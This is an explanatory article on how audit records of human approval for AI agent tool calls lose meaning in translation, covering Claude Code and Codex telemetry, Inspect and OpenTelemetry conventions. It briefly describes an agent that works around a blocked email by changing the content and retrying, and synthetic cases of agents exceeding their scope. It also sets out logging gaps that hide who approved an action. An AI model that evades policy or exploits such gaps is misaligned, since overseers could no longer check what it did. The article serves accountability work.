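# How AI agent audit records lose meaning when translated between standards

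## Agent records, schemas and the ways translation loses meaning

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out a series of steps toward a goal. *AI Agent Observability* (2025), a guide from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data, defines an agent as an application that combines a language model with reasoning and with tools that connect it to the outside world. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as the address and attachment for an email, and the software around the model runs the tool. Some agents must wait for approval before the tool runs. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks and cloud services, defines an agentic system as one that plans and acts over many steps,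 "possibly with human approval at selected stages".

A record is one stored entry about something an agent or a system did, and a log is a collection of records. Someone checking months later whether a person approved a payment may never see the agent's own record, because programs may have since rewritten it into the formats of several vendors and standards bodies. Even if every rewritten version is valid, the information about the approval can be missing or wrong.

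Records lose meaning in translation partly because people keep them for different reasons. Telemetry is data a running system emits so that engineers can monitor and debug it. An audit record lets someone else check later what the system did and by what authority. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that current development tools keep good technical histories but often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. They propose storing approvals and waivers beside the telemetry. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes records by reader. Developers can use detailed trajectories and errors, while auditors need policy versions, the scope of credentials and any overrides.

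### The questions an auditor brings

An audit question is one that an auditor must be able to answer from the records, such as "did a person approve this action before it ran?" General logging rules do not require enough detail to answer that question. The audit-record requirement in the US standard NIST SP 800-171, which CSF Tools' *03.03.02* reproduces, covers the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identities associated with it. The list does not include approval, though an organisation may add to it.

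Designers of agent logs have started to fill the gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for a tamper-evident agent log, has fields for whether a human authorized the action, who that was, what prompt the approver saw and when. It also has fields for the verdict of each policy check and for the chain of delegation when one agent works for another. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out broader questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. On the narrower matter of approval, an auditor needs answers to these:

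- Who asked for the action? It may have been a user, or another agent passing work along.
- Who approved it?
- Was the approver a person or a program?
- What exactly did the approval cover? Permission to send one file to one address is much narrower than permission to use email.
- For how long did the approval hold?
- What did a person or a policy check refuse?

Audit logs can easily omit refusals. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, changes the content and tries again, this time with a human's approval. If the log records only the sent email, a reader can't tell whether the agent was never blocked or worked around the policy.

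### One email, three translations

A schema lists and defines the fields and permitted values that records use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a small one for agents that call other agents. Its twelve fields include a timestamp, the identities of the calling and called agents, the authorization scopes, and an outcome that must be "completed", "failed" or "rejected". It has no field for a human approver. A mapping is the set of rules that turns a record in one schema into a record in another. A mapping into this schema would have to drop the approver's name or put it in a field meant for something else.

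An invented teaching example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) shows how much meaning a translation could lose. A firm's document agent emails a file to an outside address. The agent's record, tx-19, lists the user it acted for (alvarez), the tool, the recipient and a hash of the attachment, which is a fingerprint that changes if the file does. It also lists a grant, g-5531, which is a permission that an authorization server, separate from the agent, issues and records. That server logged at 10:02:11 that alvarez approved the grant for this recipient and this file. The agent's record is timed 10:02:14, and at 10:02:15 the mail gateway logged a delivery with a matching hash. The email therefore has three writers, meaning systems or parties that create a record and could omit or misstate it.

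Suppose a firm sends the agent's record to an auditor through its ordinary corporate systems. The firm runs a collector, a program that gathers telemetry from many applications, rewrites it in a common vocabulary and forwards it to a security database. Analysts use the database to search events from the whole company, and the auditor receives a report from it.

| Stop | What the record holds about the approval |
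|---|---|
| Agent's log | User alvarez; grant g-5531; recipient; attachment hash |
| Collector's output | User alvarez; approval "granted"; recipient |
| Security database | Actor alvarez; action "email sent"; approved=true |
| Auditor's report | "Approved by: alvarez" |

The first translation happens in the collector, whose vocabulary has a field for an approval's status but none for a grant number or a file hash. The second, on entry to the database, drops the recipient and changes "granted" to "true". The third happens in the report, whose template has a column for the approver. The database has no such field, so whoever wrote the query filled the column from the actor field.

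For tx-19 the report happens to be right, since alvarez did approve the grant. But an email sent under a standing rule while the agent was working for alvarez would produce the same line. The auditor cannot check which case applies because the first translation dropped the grant number.

### Arrival, structure and meaning

Nothing in that chain would have raised an error. Following an ISO/IEC standard for connected devices, *Semantic Interoperability in Data Spaces* (van den Berg, Berwanger and colleagues, 2024) separates three levels of agreement between systems that help to explain why. Transport interoperability means that the data arrive, syntactic interoperability means that the receiver can read them in a known format and grammar, and semantic interoperability means that both sides attach the same meaning to them. The email's record arrived and its fields parsed at every stop, but the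 meaning changed at the last one. In the database, "actor" meant the user the agent was working for, and the report presented that user as the person who gave permission.

Systems tend to flag a record that fails to arrive or parse, but a record with the wrong meaning looks like any other. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, tested which defects structural checks detect, using records of institutional decisions in general. Brandes made 164 variants of three synthetic records, each with one defect. Schema validation rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all empty. Because Brandes seeded the defects and wrote the schema, the results don't show how often real records go wrong. A stricter schema could require non-empty text, but it could not ensure that the text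 was true. A false record passed all four of the mechanical checks that Brandes devised.

Brandes also points out that people read status words too broadly, taking "accepted" for "true" and "released" for "cleared for any use". "Approved" is easy to misread in the same way.

Van den Berg and colleagues doubt that one shared schema with strict definitions can eliminate the need for translation. Organisations work under different laws and run different processes, so a standard that all of them can adopt has to leave some room for variation, and some mapping work remains. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Cloud computing — Interoperability and portability* (2017) calls it "meaningless" to declare systems interoperable without analysing exactly what they must exchange.

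### When a mapping preserves a question

Almost every mapping discards something, and usually that is fine. An auditor who wants to know who approved an email does not need to know how many milliseconds the tool call took. Loss therefore has to be loss relative to a question. Write f for the mapping and q for the audit question. Then f preserves q exactly when any two source records that f makes identical have the same answer to q:

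if f(x) = f(y), then q(x) = q(y).

Database theorists call this condition determinacy. Fan, Geerts and Zheng (2012), in *View Determinacy for Preserving Selected Information in Data Transformations*, apply it to whole databases and prove that it holds exactly when some procedure can compute the answer from the target data alone. If such a procedure exists, identical targets must give identical answers. Conversely, if identical targets always have identical answers, pairing each target with its answer gives the procedure.

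An agent's action might be permitted because a person approved it, a saved rule matched it, or an automated reviewer (a model that approves or denies another agent's requests in place of a person) let it through. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex log their own versions of these values. If a mapping turns all three into approved=true, the translated record no longer shows which one applied.

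| Source value | Target value | Did the action have permission? | Did a person give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | approved=true | Yes | Yes |
| Saved rule | approved=true | Yes | No |
| Automated reviewer | approved=true | Yes | No |

The three source records are identical after translation. Their answers in the third column agree, so that question can still be answered from the translated record. Their answers in the fourth column differ, and even one differing pair is enough to show that the translated record can't answer that question.

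The saved rule is hard to classify because a person may have written it, and whether that counts as a person's approval depends on the policy. In Zhao and colleagues' example, one approval may cover a batch of documents for a single recipient, but a grant that an agent obtains for itself does not count. Someone has to settle these points before running the test, or two careful people will fill in the last column differently.

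If f makes two different records identical, the next mapping in a chain receives the same input for both and must produce the same output. No later product can recover the distinction, so the auditor has to go back to the original record or to another writer's record of the same event.

The condition applies to the whole translated record, so checking a single field can mislead. If the mapping had also written approver_type=person, the second question could still be answered, even though approved=true merges the values. Passing the test does not mean that the reader can understand the result. If the mapping writes 1, 2 and 3 for the three approval values, it keeps all the information, but an auditor without the code table cannot use it. The source record may also have been false or incomplete. Zhao and colleagues use much the same reasoning about identical records to prove what an auditor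 cannot conclude from them.

Anyone can run the test by hand, as above, when a field has a short list of permitted values, but no program can run it for every mapping. In *The Hunt for a Red Spider*, Gogacz and Marcinkowski (2015) proved the problem undecidable for conjunctive queries, a basic class that matches values across tables, when databases are allowed to be infinite. In *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed that a program can run the test when the mapping only selects rows and drops columns, the row selection meets a technical condition, and the question never joins a table to itself. Filtering records and dropping fields is a good part of what a log collector does, but the result doesn't cover mappings that combine entries from several logs.

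### Six kinds of loss

| Kind of loss | Example |
|---|---|
| Dropped field | "Approved: send this file to outside counsel" becomes "approved: send" |
| Merged values | "Person" and "saved rule" both become approved=true |
| Invented detail | The target requires an approver's name, so the mapping supplies the account owner's |
| Absence read as a value | No approval entry arrives, and the target stores approved=false |
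| Broken link between records | The grant number disappears, and nobody can match the email to its grant |
| Changed definition, same name | "Approved" means a person's click in version 1 and any permission in version 2 |

Dropping a single field can make it impossible to check whether an agent complied with a policy. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant records has, nobody can decide compliance from the log, no matter how many events it contains. Zhao and colleagues found such a gap in a September 2026 internet draft on agent identity, which requires audit records to include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient.

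A definition can merge two values before anyone writes a mapping. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), a draft international standard, defines a "controller" as an "authorized human or another external agent" that exercises control over a system. A log that recorded only that a controller had stepped in would not show whether the controller was a person or a program. The definition allows a schema to add a field that separates the two, but the schema's designers would have to think of adding it.

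Unlike other kinds of loss, invented detail can pass the preservation test. Suppose no source record names an approver, so the correct answer to "who approved it?" is "unknown" for every record. A mapping that enters the account owner's name as the approver on every record still passes, because no two records with different answers have been confused. Readers of the translated records will nevertheless wrongly conclude that the account owner was the approver. The test therefore has to be combined with agreement on what the records mean.

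Missing records cause a similar error. Nian and colleagues concede that their measure of log coverage cannot by itself distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, and regard the problem as open. In another of Zhao and colleagues' made-up emails, the authorization server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration. No grant turns up for that email, but reporting a violation on that basis would be a mistake, because the grant may have existed. A mapping that turns the missing record into approved=false makes this mistake automatically.

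Links between records break most easily when one agent or service passes work to another. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not who set the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsibility for keeping such trails coherent across agents and organisations. That is sensible while the agents are running, but the people who maintain the collector and the security database usually work elsewhere, and their mappings can remove the same links afterwards. Fan and colleagues' version of the test is the one to use here because it covers whole databases, and each record may look intact even when the connection between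 two of them is lost.

Checking each version of a mapping separately can miss a change in a definition. Suppose version 1 writes "approved" only for a person's click, while version 2 writes it for any permission and puts the type of approver in a new field. Each version preserves the information about who gave permission. But an auditor who searches a year of records spanning both versions and reads only the old field can't tell whether "approved" means that a person clicked. Storing the schema version with each record would let the auditor tell the two meanings apart, provided that every later mapping keeps the version number.

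## Who approved a tool call in Claude Code and Codex logs

An audit record can be unclear about whether a person approved an action even before it is translated to another standard, because the agent's own software has to fit the answer into a short list of permitted values. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that edit files, run commands on a developer's computer and call outside services. Some of these tool calls need permission first. Both agents can send telemetry in OpenTelemetry's format, including a tool_decision event that records whether a call got permission.

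Anthropic and OpenAI both treat these events as evidence. Anthropic's monitoring guide for Claude Code calls OpenTelemetry events "the audit data source for Claude Code activity". OpenAI (2026) reports that when an alert comes in, its security team's triage tool reads approval decisions from the logs of its internal Codex use. At best, such an event is a confirmation, an entry showing that someone answered an approval prompt in the agent's own interface. Only the agent writes this entry, whereas in the email example a separate server recorded the grant.

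### Claude Code's six sources

Each tool_decision event in Claude Code records a decision, either "accept" or "reject", and a source, which is where the decision came from. The source has six permitted values, four of which begin with "user_". The meaning of those four depends on how the session started. In an interactive session, a developer answers prompts at a terminal. A program can also run Claude Code, either through the Agent SDK (a software library for building on it) or with the -p option, which starts it without the interactive screen (called headless mode).

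| Source | Meaning in an interactive session | Difference in an SDK or -p session |
|---|---|---|
| config | Claude Code decided without a prompt, or the prompt itself failed | Leaves out later calls that a person's earlier choice covers |
| hook | A hook, which is code attached to the agent, returned the decision | None |
| user_permanent | A person chose "Yes, and don't ask again" | Also covers every later call that matches the saved rule |
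| user_temporary | A person chose "Yes", either once or for the rest of the session | Also covers later calls under the session-long choice |
| user_abort | A person dismissed the prompt without answering | Also covers interrupting the agent while a request is pending |
| user_reject | A person chose "No" | Also covers calls that match a deny rule in personal settings |

This was the list in October 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced no change to it in the release notes from 30 October to 10 November, and Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2026) lists none for version 2.1.335, released at the start of December.

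The value config is the least informative for an auditor. Claude Code uses it when project settings, a rule in the developer's personal settings, or the employer's central policy allows a call. It also uses config for command-line flags, the session's permission mode, an earlier session-long choice in an interactive session, and tools that are inherently safe. According to the guide, the event "doesn't indicate which of these sources matched". These sources differ greatly in authority. The employer's policy is a decision by the organisation, while a project's settings file can come with code that a developer downloaded from a stranger.

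The permission mode is the most awkward of these causes. In bypassPermissions mode, Claude Code skips most prompts. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that judges whether a call is safe) replaces many of them. Anthropic puts decisions that follow from the active mode under config, so a call the classifier allowed appears to get the same value as one that matched a saved rule. If so, the source field doesn't distinguish two of the three routes to permission in the earlier approved=true example, even before a collector receives the data.

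An auditor can recover part of the difference from another event, which Claude Code emits whenever the permission mode changes. The event records the old and new modes, so the auditor can work out which calls ran in auto mode. But a session that starts in auto mode and stays there may never emit one. Knowing that a call ran in auto mode also doesn't establish who approved it, since the call may have bypassed the classifier because the tool was safe or a saved rule allowed it.

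The hook value is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic lists five types of hook: a command, a prompt to a model, an agent, a tool on another server, and a web request. A shell script, a model or a web service could therefore have made the decision, and a company could put a person behind the web service. Claude Code logs the type of every hook when a session starts. If only one hook in the session could have applied, its type is enough to identify the kind of decision-maker, except that a web request hook leaves open whether a person decided.

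### One hundred calls, fifteen answers

A constructed example shows how much the type of session matters. Suppose Claude Code makes the same 100 tool calls twice, once in an interactive session and once in an application that runs it through the SDK, and all of them go ahead. A developer answers "don't ask again" for five calls, and 65 later calls match the rules those answers saved. The developer gives one-time approval to another ten. The remaining 20 use inherently safe tools, so no prompt appears.

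| What happened | Calls | Source in the interactive log | Source in the SDK log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chose "don't ask again" | 5 | user_permanent | user_permanent |
| Call matched one of those saved rules | 65 | config | user_permanent |
| Developer chose "Yes" once | 10 | user_temporary | user_temporary |
| Safe tool, no prompt | 20 | config | config |
| Total with a "user_" source | | 15 | 80 |

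Counting "user_" values as human approvals gives 15% for the first session and 80% for the second, even though the developer gave the same 15 answers in both.

The source field in the SDK log fails the preservation test from the previous section for the question "did a person answer a prompt for this particular call?" A "don't ask again" answer and a later match of its rule have the same source, but a person answered a prompt only in the first case. The source field in the interactive log distinguishes the two, because Claude Code writes a "user_" value there only for the answer itself.

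The SDK log is more useful if an auditor instead asks whether the permission goes back to something a person chose at a prompt. The auditor can answer that correctly for all 100 calls from the SDK log, but not from the interactive log, which puts both the 65 rule matches and the 20 safe calls under config. If a company combines both kinds of log in one database and keeps only the source field, the auditor can't answer either question.

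The SDK reading becomes even less reliable over time. Choosing "Don't ask again" saves a rule in the developer's personal settings, where it remains after the session ends. A headless job running overnight months later could log `user_permanent` for each call that matches the rule, even though nobody is there to approve it. To find out when the person chose that option, an auditor has to search older logs, if they still exist.

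It's also unclear whether the "user" in an SDK session is a person. Claude Code sends permission requests to canUseTool, a function that the host application supplies, or to a tool that the application designates. Either could prompt a person or return "yes" automatically. Claude Code receives only the answer, so the "user_" values don't prove that anyone was shown a prompt.

If an administrator turns on tracing, a beta feature that is off by default, Claude Code records how long each tool call waited for a permission decision. A wait of forty seconds would suggest that a person made the decision, while a wait of a few milliseconds would suggest a rule. A slow hook or a classifier also takes time, so the length of the wait can at most support other evidence of who or what decided.

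### Refusals that no person made

Until version 2.1.216, Claude Code also attributed refusals to people who hadn't refused. It logged the source as `user_reject` when a permission request failed, for instance because `canUseTool` returned an invalid result or the input stream closed. It logged the same source when a user interrupted the agent while an SDK request was pending. Since that version, it has logged `config` for failed requests and `user_abort` for those interruptions.

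If an application's callback breaks and twelve requests fail overnight, version 2.1.215 logs twelve refusals by a user. Version 2.1.216 logs twelve automatic refusals under config, the value for a deny rule in project settings or company policy. The new value is less misleading because it no longer attributes the refusals to a person, but neither log shows that the callback broke. An auditor comparing refusals across the two versions would also see user refusals drop when only the labelling had changed, which is the "changed definition, same name" kind of loss.

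If an event is missing, the log may not show refusals at all. A user of version 2.1.42 ran the same web search in an interactive session and in headless mode. The telemetry from the interactive session contained one tool_decision event and two tool_result events, which record the outcome of a call. The telemetry from the headless session contained one tool_result event and no tool_decision event.

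For calls that ran, the effect is small, as the user thought, because tool_result also includes the decision and its source. But Claude Code emits no tool_result for a rejected call, so under this fault a refusal in a headless session would produce neither event. Nian and colleagues' example of the blocked email has the same gap.

Anthropic seems to have fixed the fault. Its October 2026 guide specifies what tool_decision contains in -p sessions, including user_reject for a deny rule, a value that tool_result never has. It is less certain which release contained the fix. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists none in the April releases from 2.1.91 to 2.1.114. According to claudekit, a site that summarises Claude Code's releases, version 2.1.161 fixed a related bug that made Claude Code silently drop log events, including tool_decision, if they came before telemetry had finished starting up.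 That bug may explain the missing headless events, or it may be a separate problem. For headless sessions from around version 2.1.42, a log that shows no refusals is not evidence that no tool calls were refused.

Coding agents also have a growing number of ways to refuse a call without asking anyone. In November 2026 Anthropic added a setting that makes Claude Code deny any call that would otherwise ask the user for approval. With that setting on, a log may contain no human refusals simply because nobody had the chance to refuse.

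### Names and details on the event

Every Claude Code event also has identity fields. When a developer signs in with a Claude account and starts a session, those fields hold the developer's email address and account numbers, whatever the source of the decision. The report template in the email example would therefore credit the developer with approving calls that the employer's policy allowed, as well as calls the developer approved by hand.

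In shared Slack sessions, the user fields don't identify a developer. Claude Tag, an Anthropic product, lets members of a Slack channel give Claude work by mentioning it. Claude then acts under an identity that belongs to the whole organisation, and Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to find out who tagged it. The events do include a session identifier that leads to the session's transcript, where an auditor can look for the person who made the request.

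Sessions that use a plain API key, or that reach the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, have no Claude account, so the log identifies only the session and the installation. Anthropic advises administrators to add each user's identity through central settings or a launch script. Whoever maintains that script then sets the name on the event. If two developers share a script, the log may give both the same name.

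By default, the event also omits what the approval covered. It contains the tool's name, such as Bash for shell commands, but includes the command only if an administrator turns on a setting for extra detail. Without that setting, an outside tool that a user has connected appears only as "mcp_tool". An auditor would learn that a developer approved a shell command, but not whether it listed a folder or deleted it. Leaving the detail out is reasonable because commands can contain secrets, and Anthropic recommends the setting only where the collector is cleared to hold them.

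Even with full detail, the input that someone approved can differ from the input that ran, because a permission decision in Claude Code can rewrite a call's input. The tool_decision and tool_result events may then contain different inputs. Both events include the same identifier for the call, so an auditor can compare them unless a mapping has dropped the identifier or one of the events.

### Codex's decisions and sources

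Codex uses two fields for information that Claude Code mostly puts in one. OpenAI's *OpenTelemetry events*, which introduced this telemetry in September 2025, gives the tool_decision event four possible decisions (approved, approved_for_session, denied and abort) and a separate source field, which is either config or user. Each event also includes the tool's name, a call identifier, the Codex version and, where available, the user's account.

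Codex records different decisions when a person approves one action and when they approve that type of action for the whole session. Claude Code records both a one-time yes and a session-long yes to file edits as user_temporary. A mapping from Codex's approved_for_session to Claude Code's user_temporary would therefore be inexact, and whoever writes it should label it that way.

OpenAI's catalogue of events doesn't define how Codex logs the later calls that a session-long approval covers. Claude Code's interactive and SDK sessions log such calls differently. If Codex logs each later call as `approved_for_session` with the source `user`, a count of human approvals will be too high, as in the SDK log above. If it logs them with the source `config`, the count will be right, but the log won't link those calls to the person's choice. An auditor would have to run a short test session to find out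 which it does.

Codex also splits the evidence between events. In that catalogue, the tool_result event includes the call's arguments and output but no approval, while tool_decision has the approval without the arguments. To learn what a person approved, an auditor has to join the two events on the call's identifier. If a collector drops the identifier, the auditor has no reliable way to match approvals to arguments.

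Whether an auditor can see approvals also depends on the type of telemetry. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) removed tool_decision events, account details and raw prompts from the traces that Codex exports, so that the company could safely turn on tracing for its employees. It left its security logging unchanged. An auditor who receives the traces without the logs will find no approvals and could wrongly conclude that nobody gave any.

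### When a model answers the prompt

Codex normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Any action beyond those limits requires approval. At first, a person had to approve it unless a saved rule already allowed it. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI* added a setting for who answers these requests. It could be set to "user" or to "guardian_subagent", a second model that gathers context, judges the risk, and approves or denies the request.

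On 19 March 2026 OpenAI gave the reviewing model its own source value in the log, automated_reviewer (*codex-otel*, 2026). Direct approvals by a person keep the source user, and approvals from settings keep config, so an auditor can now tell all three apart without consulting another event. Later releases may have added other sources.

The descriptions of the two changes don't show what Codex logged for the reviewer before 19 March. The original list had only `config` and `user`, so unless someone extended it in the meantime, the reviewer's decisions were either logged under one of those values or produced no event. The title of the March change, "Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly", suggests that they shared a value with something else. If that value was `user`, approvals given by a model were recorded as given by a person.

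The uncertainty affects only sessions that used the reviewer, which was then an experimental option that people had to switch on. For those sessions, an auditor shouldn't take the source "user" as proof of a human decision in any version without the March change. The version number on the event is a better guide than the date, since some people would have kept running older versions.

The distinction grew more important as the reviewer took over most approvals. OpenAI released it as Auto-review in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the company's own use, sessions with Auto-review stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it. By then, most of OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop app,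 measured in tokens, ran with Auto-review.

The same team illustrated the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal deployment:

| Step | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied, and Codex continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Reviewer denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have required a person to answer 720 prompts, whereas Codex stopped for a person three times with Auto-review. A log that recorded Auto-review's approvals under `user` would have wrongly attributed 713 decisions to a person. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios depend on the task and on how an organisation sets up its sandbox, so another company's numbers could be quite different.

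A reviewer's approval is also a different kind of evidence from a person's. The reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases where an agent went too far, such as by transferring data it shouldn't have, and 99.3% of a set of prompt-injection attacks (hidden instructions in content that the agent reads). People aren't reliable either. One risk of constant prompts, according to Trębacz and colleagues, is that users approve commands without fully understanding them, out of fatigue or lack of expertise. They also found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had saved a rule allowing every command that begins with "python", which can run almost anything, so an approval under config may rest on a rule that loose.

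A user and a model can both approve the same action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that it changes who answers a request but not the sandbox's limits. If the reviewer model denies an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can deny the action again. If the retry succeeds, a source field with one value can record only one of the two approvals. To learn about the user's approval, an auditor would have to find the override in the session's history.

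The source also doesn't show what standard the reviewer applied. Companies can replace part of the reviewer's policy with their own text, and individual users can set a local policy where the company hasn't. Two events with the source automated_reviewer may therefore reflect different rules, and the fields in OpenAI's original catalogue include no policy version. By default, Codex keeps transcripts of the review sessions on the user's computer, where an auditor can look for the reviewer's reasons, but the transcripts aren't sent to the collector with the event.

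None of Claude Code's six sources corresponds to Codex's automated_reviewer. An organisation that uses both agents could count model-approved calls directly in Codex but would have to estimate them in Claude Code from changes of permission mode.

### Approval records in Inspect

Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for testing AI models, allows a wider set of decisions. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, an approver can approve a call, modify it, reject it, escalate it to the next approver or terminate the test run. Each decision can include an explanation. The approver may be a person at a terminal, an automatic rule or custom code, which can include a model's assessment.

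Two of Inspect's approval decisions, "modify" and "escalate", have no equivalent value in Claude Code or Codex. For "modify", Inspect records both the model's proposed call and its replacement in the approval event. Claude Code can also change a call during approval, but an auditor has to notice the difference between two events. "Escalate" shows that a first approver declined to decide and passed the call on. For instance, a policy can approve a list of safe commands automatically and send everything else to a person.

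Inspect records less when it tests an agent that runs its own tools. It checks each call in the model's response before passing the response to the agent, but it never observes the calls running, so its log contains approval decisions without any record of execution. If a response contains two calls and the approver accepts the first but rejects the second, Inspect discards both, but the log still contains an approval for the first. UK AISI states that such an approval means the call "was permitted, not that it was executed".

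For those agents, the log also leaves out every decision by the built-in automatic approver. Someone counting the logged approvals would see mostly human ones and might conclude that people reviewed nearly everything. UK AISI advises using a different approver where a complete record matters.

Even a complete approval record may not cover every tool call. In one Codex mode, the model writes a script and proposes a single call to run it. Under Inspect, the approver reviews that call, but no policy reviews the calls the script then makes to tools on the host computer. The log would contain one approval, however many calls the script made.

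## OpenTelemetry's shared vocabulary for agent traces

Claude Code and Codex send their approval events in OpenTelemetry's format, but Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own field names and values. OpenTelemetry also publishes a common vocabulary for generative AI, so that people can read records from any agent without learning each vendor's terms. If that vocabulary included terms for approvals, much of the translation between products would be unnecessary.

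### Spans, attributes and events

A span records one operation. It has a start time, an end time and usually the identifier of a parent span, which records the larger operation it belongs to. Spans with the same trace identifier form a trace, a tree showing how one request led to others. Attributes are named values on a span, such as the name of the model. An event records something that happened at a single moment, and a program can attach it to a span or write it to a log.

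Semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for all of these. They let people who work independently on monitoring code for different libraries describe a web request in the same way (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Wang points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) that sharing a data format isn't enough for that.

In April 2024, OpenTelemetry set up a group to write conventions for generative AI, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). The conventions first covered model calls and later added agents, tools and evaluation. Their field names begin with `gen_ai`.

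| Part of an agent's run | Span or event | What it can record |
|---|---|---|
| An agent starts a task | `invoke_agent` span | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier |
| The agent calls a model | `chat` span | Provider, model requested, model that answered, token counts, reason the model stopped |
| A tool runs | `execute_tool` span | Tool's name and type, call identifier, arguments, result |
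| Messages go in and out | Fields on a span, or a separate event | System instructions, chat history, the model's reply |
| Someone or something scores the output | `gen_ai.evaluation.result` event | Name of the measure, score, label, explanation |

The label on an evaluation matters because a score alone can be ambiguous. For example, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which lists these fields, notes that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" from one evaluator and "not relevant" from another.

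Even a token count can mean different things under the same field name. Under OpenTelemetry's convention, the input token count should include cached tokens, which are parts of the prompt that the provider has stored from an earlier call. Anthropic's interface reports cached tokens separately. For a prompt with 900 cached tokens and 100 new ones, a library that copies Anthropic's input count into the field records 100, while one that follows the convention records 1,000. Both are valid integers in the right field. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, advises developers to normalise token counts before using them in a cost dashboard.

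### The email as a span

Suppose the document agent from the earlier example recorded its email, tx-19, as an `execute_tool` span.

| Fact about the email | Place in the span |
|---|---|
| The agent used its email tool | `gen_ai.operation.name` = execute_tool; `gen_ai.tool.name` = send_email |
| Which call it was | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` |
| When it happened | The span's start and end times |
| Recipient and attachment | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, if the firm records arguments |
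| The agent acted for alvarez | No `gen_ai` field |
| Grant g-5531 covered the email | No `gen_ai` field |

A developer could add a custom attribute for the grant number, but it would keep its meaning only if everyone who writes a later mapping knows what it is for. OpenTelemetry also has general fields, outside the AI conventions, that identify a user. These fields show whose session it was, but not whether that person approved the action. The same ambiguity produced "Approved by: alvarez" in the auditor's report.

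None of the 50 current fields in OpenTelemetry's list records an approval, who gave it or what action it covers. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* reaches the same conclusion and attributes the gap to the spec being written for developers who are debugging. The list stopped growing when OpenTelemetry moved the conventions elsewhere in 2026, so approval fields could have been added since. Wang's October account of the new version includes operations that the list lacks, such as planning and memory, but no approval.

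Refusals are even harder to find. An `execute_tool` span describes a tool running, so a call that someone refused may never get one. The preceding `chat` span can still show that the model stopped to call a tool, but if no tool span follows, an auditor can't tell whether the call was refused, something crashed or the span was lost.

A developer could record an approval as an evaluation event instead, with "tool approval" as the measure and "pass" as the label, because both fields accept free text. Other people's software would then treat the approval as a quality score and might average it with the rest. Someone could also make the reverse mistake and read a model's "pass" score for an answer as permission to act on it.

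### Proposals to record decisions

Several people have asked OpenTelemetry to fill the gap. In *Proposal* (issue 3244 on GitHub, where the project develops its conventions), the user slovingu8688-beep requested an event for a decision that a system evaluated but deliberately did not carry out. The user argued that the conventions cover execution well, but that after an incident or in a regulatory audit, teams often have to prove that something was considered and stopped. The issue carries the label "experts needed", which OpenTelemetry uses when its general approvers don't feel able to approve a change themselves.

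The discussion moved away from a new event and towards extending an old one. In January 2026 Nick-heo-eg (2026) opened pull request 3336, a concrete change to the conventions, which added four optional fields to the evaluation event:

- the phase in which the decision took place
- the path that the system selected
- the alternatives that it evaluated
- whether a human was in the loop

One example was an automatic safety check before an action, and another was a spending limit that sent the decision to a person. The fourth field would have helped show whether a person or a program decided, though it had no room for the person's name. A later revision dropped that field. The remaining fields could show that a system had chosen "allow" over "block" but not who had made the choice.

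In January, the pull request was waiting for approval from the owners of that part of the specification, and none of its four fields is in OpenTelemetry's list. Pull request 3233, for a span describing a guardrail (a check that can block or change what an agent does), also went unmerged. Microsoft has a similar span in its own distribution of OpenTelemetry and recommends making it a child of the operation the guardrail protects, which would tie each decision to one action. However, this span is vendor-specific and not part of OpenTelemetry's shared vocabulary.

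In May 2026, eeee2345's *OTEP* proposed fields for threat detection results, including an action field with the values "allow", "block", "warn" and "ask". The value "ask" was for cases sent to a person for approval. It would record the request but not whether the person approved it, so that decision would have to be recorded elsewhere.

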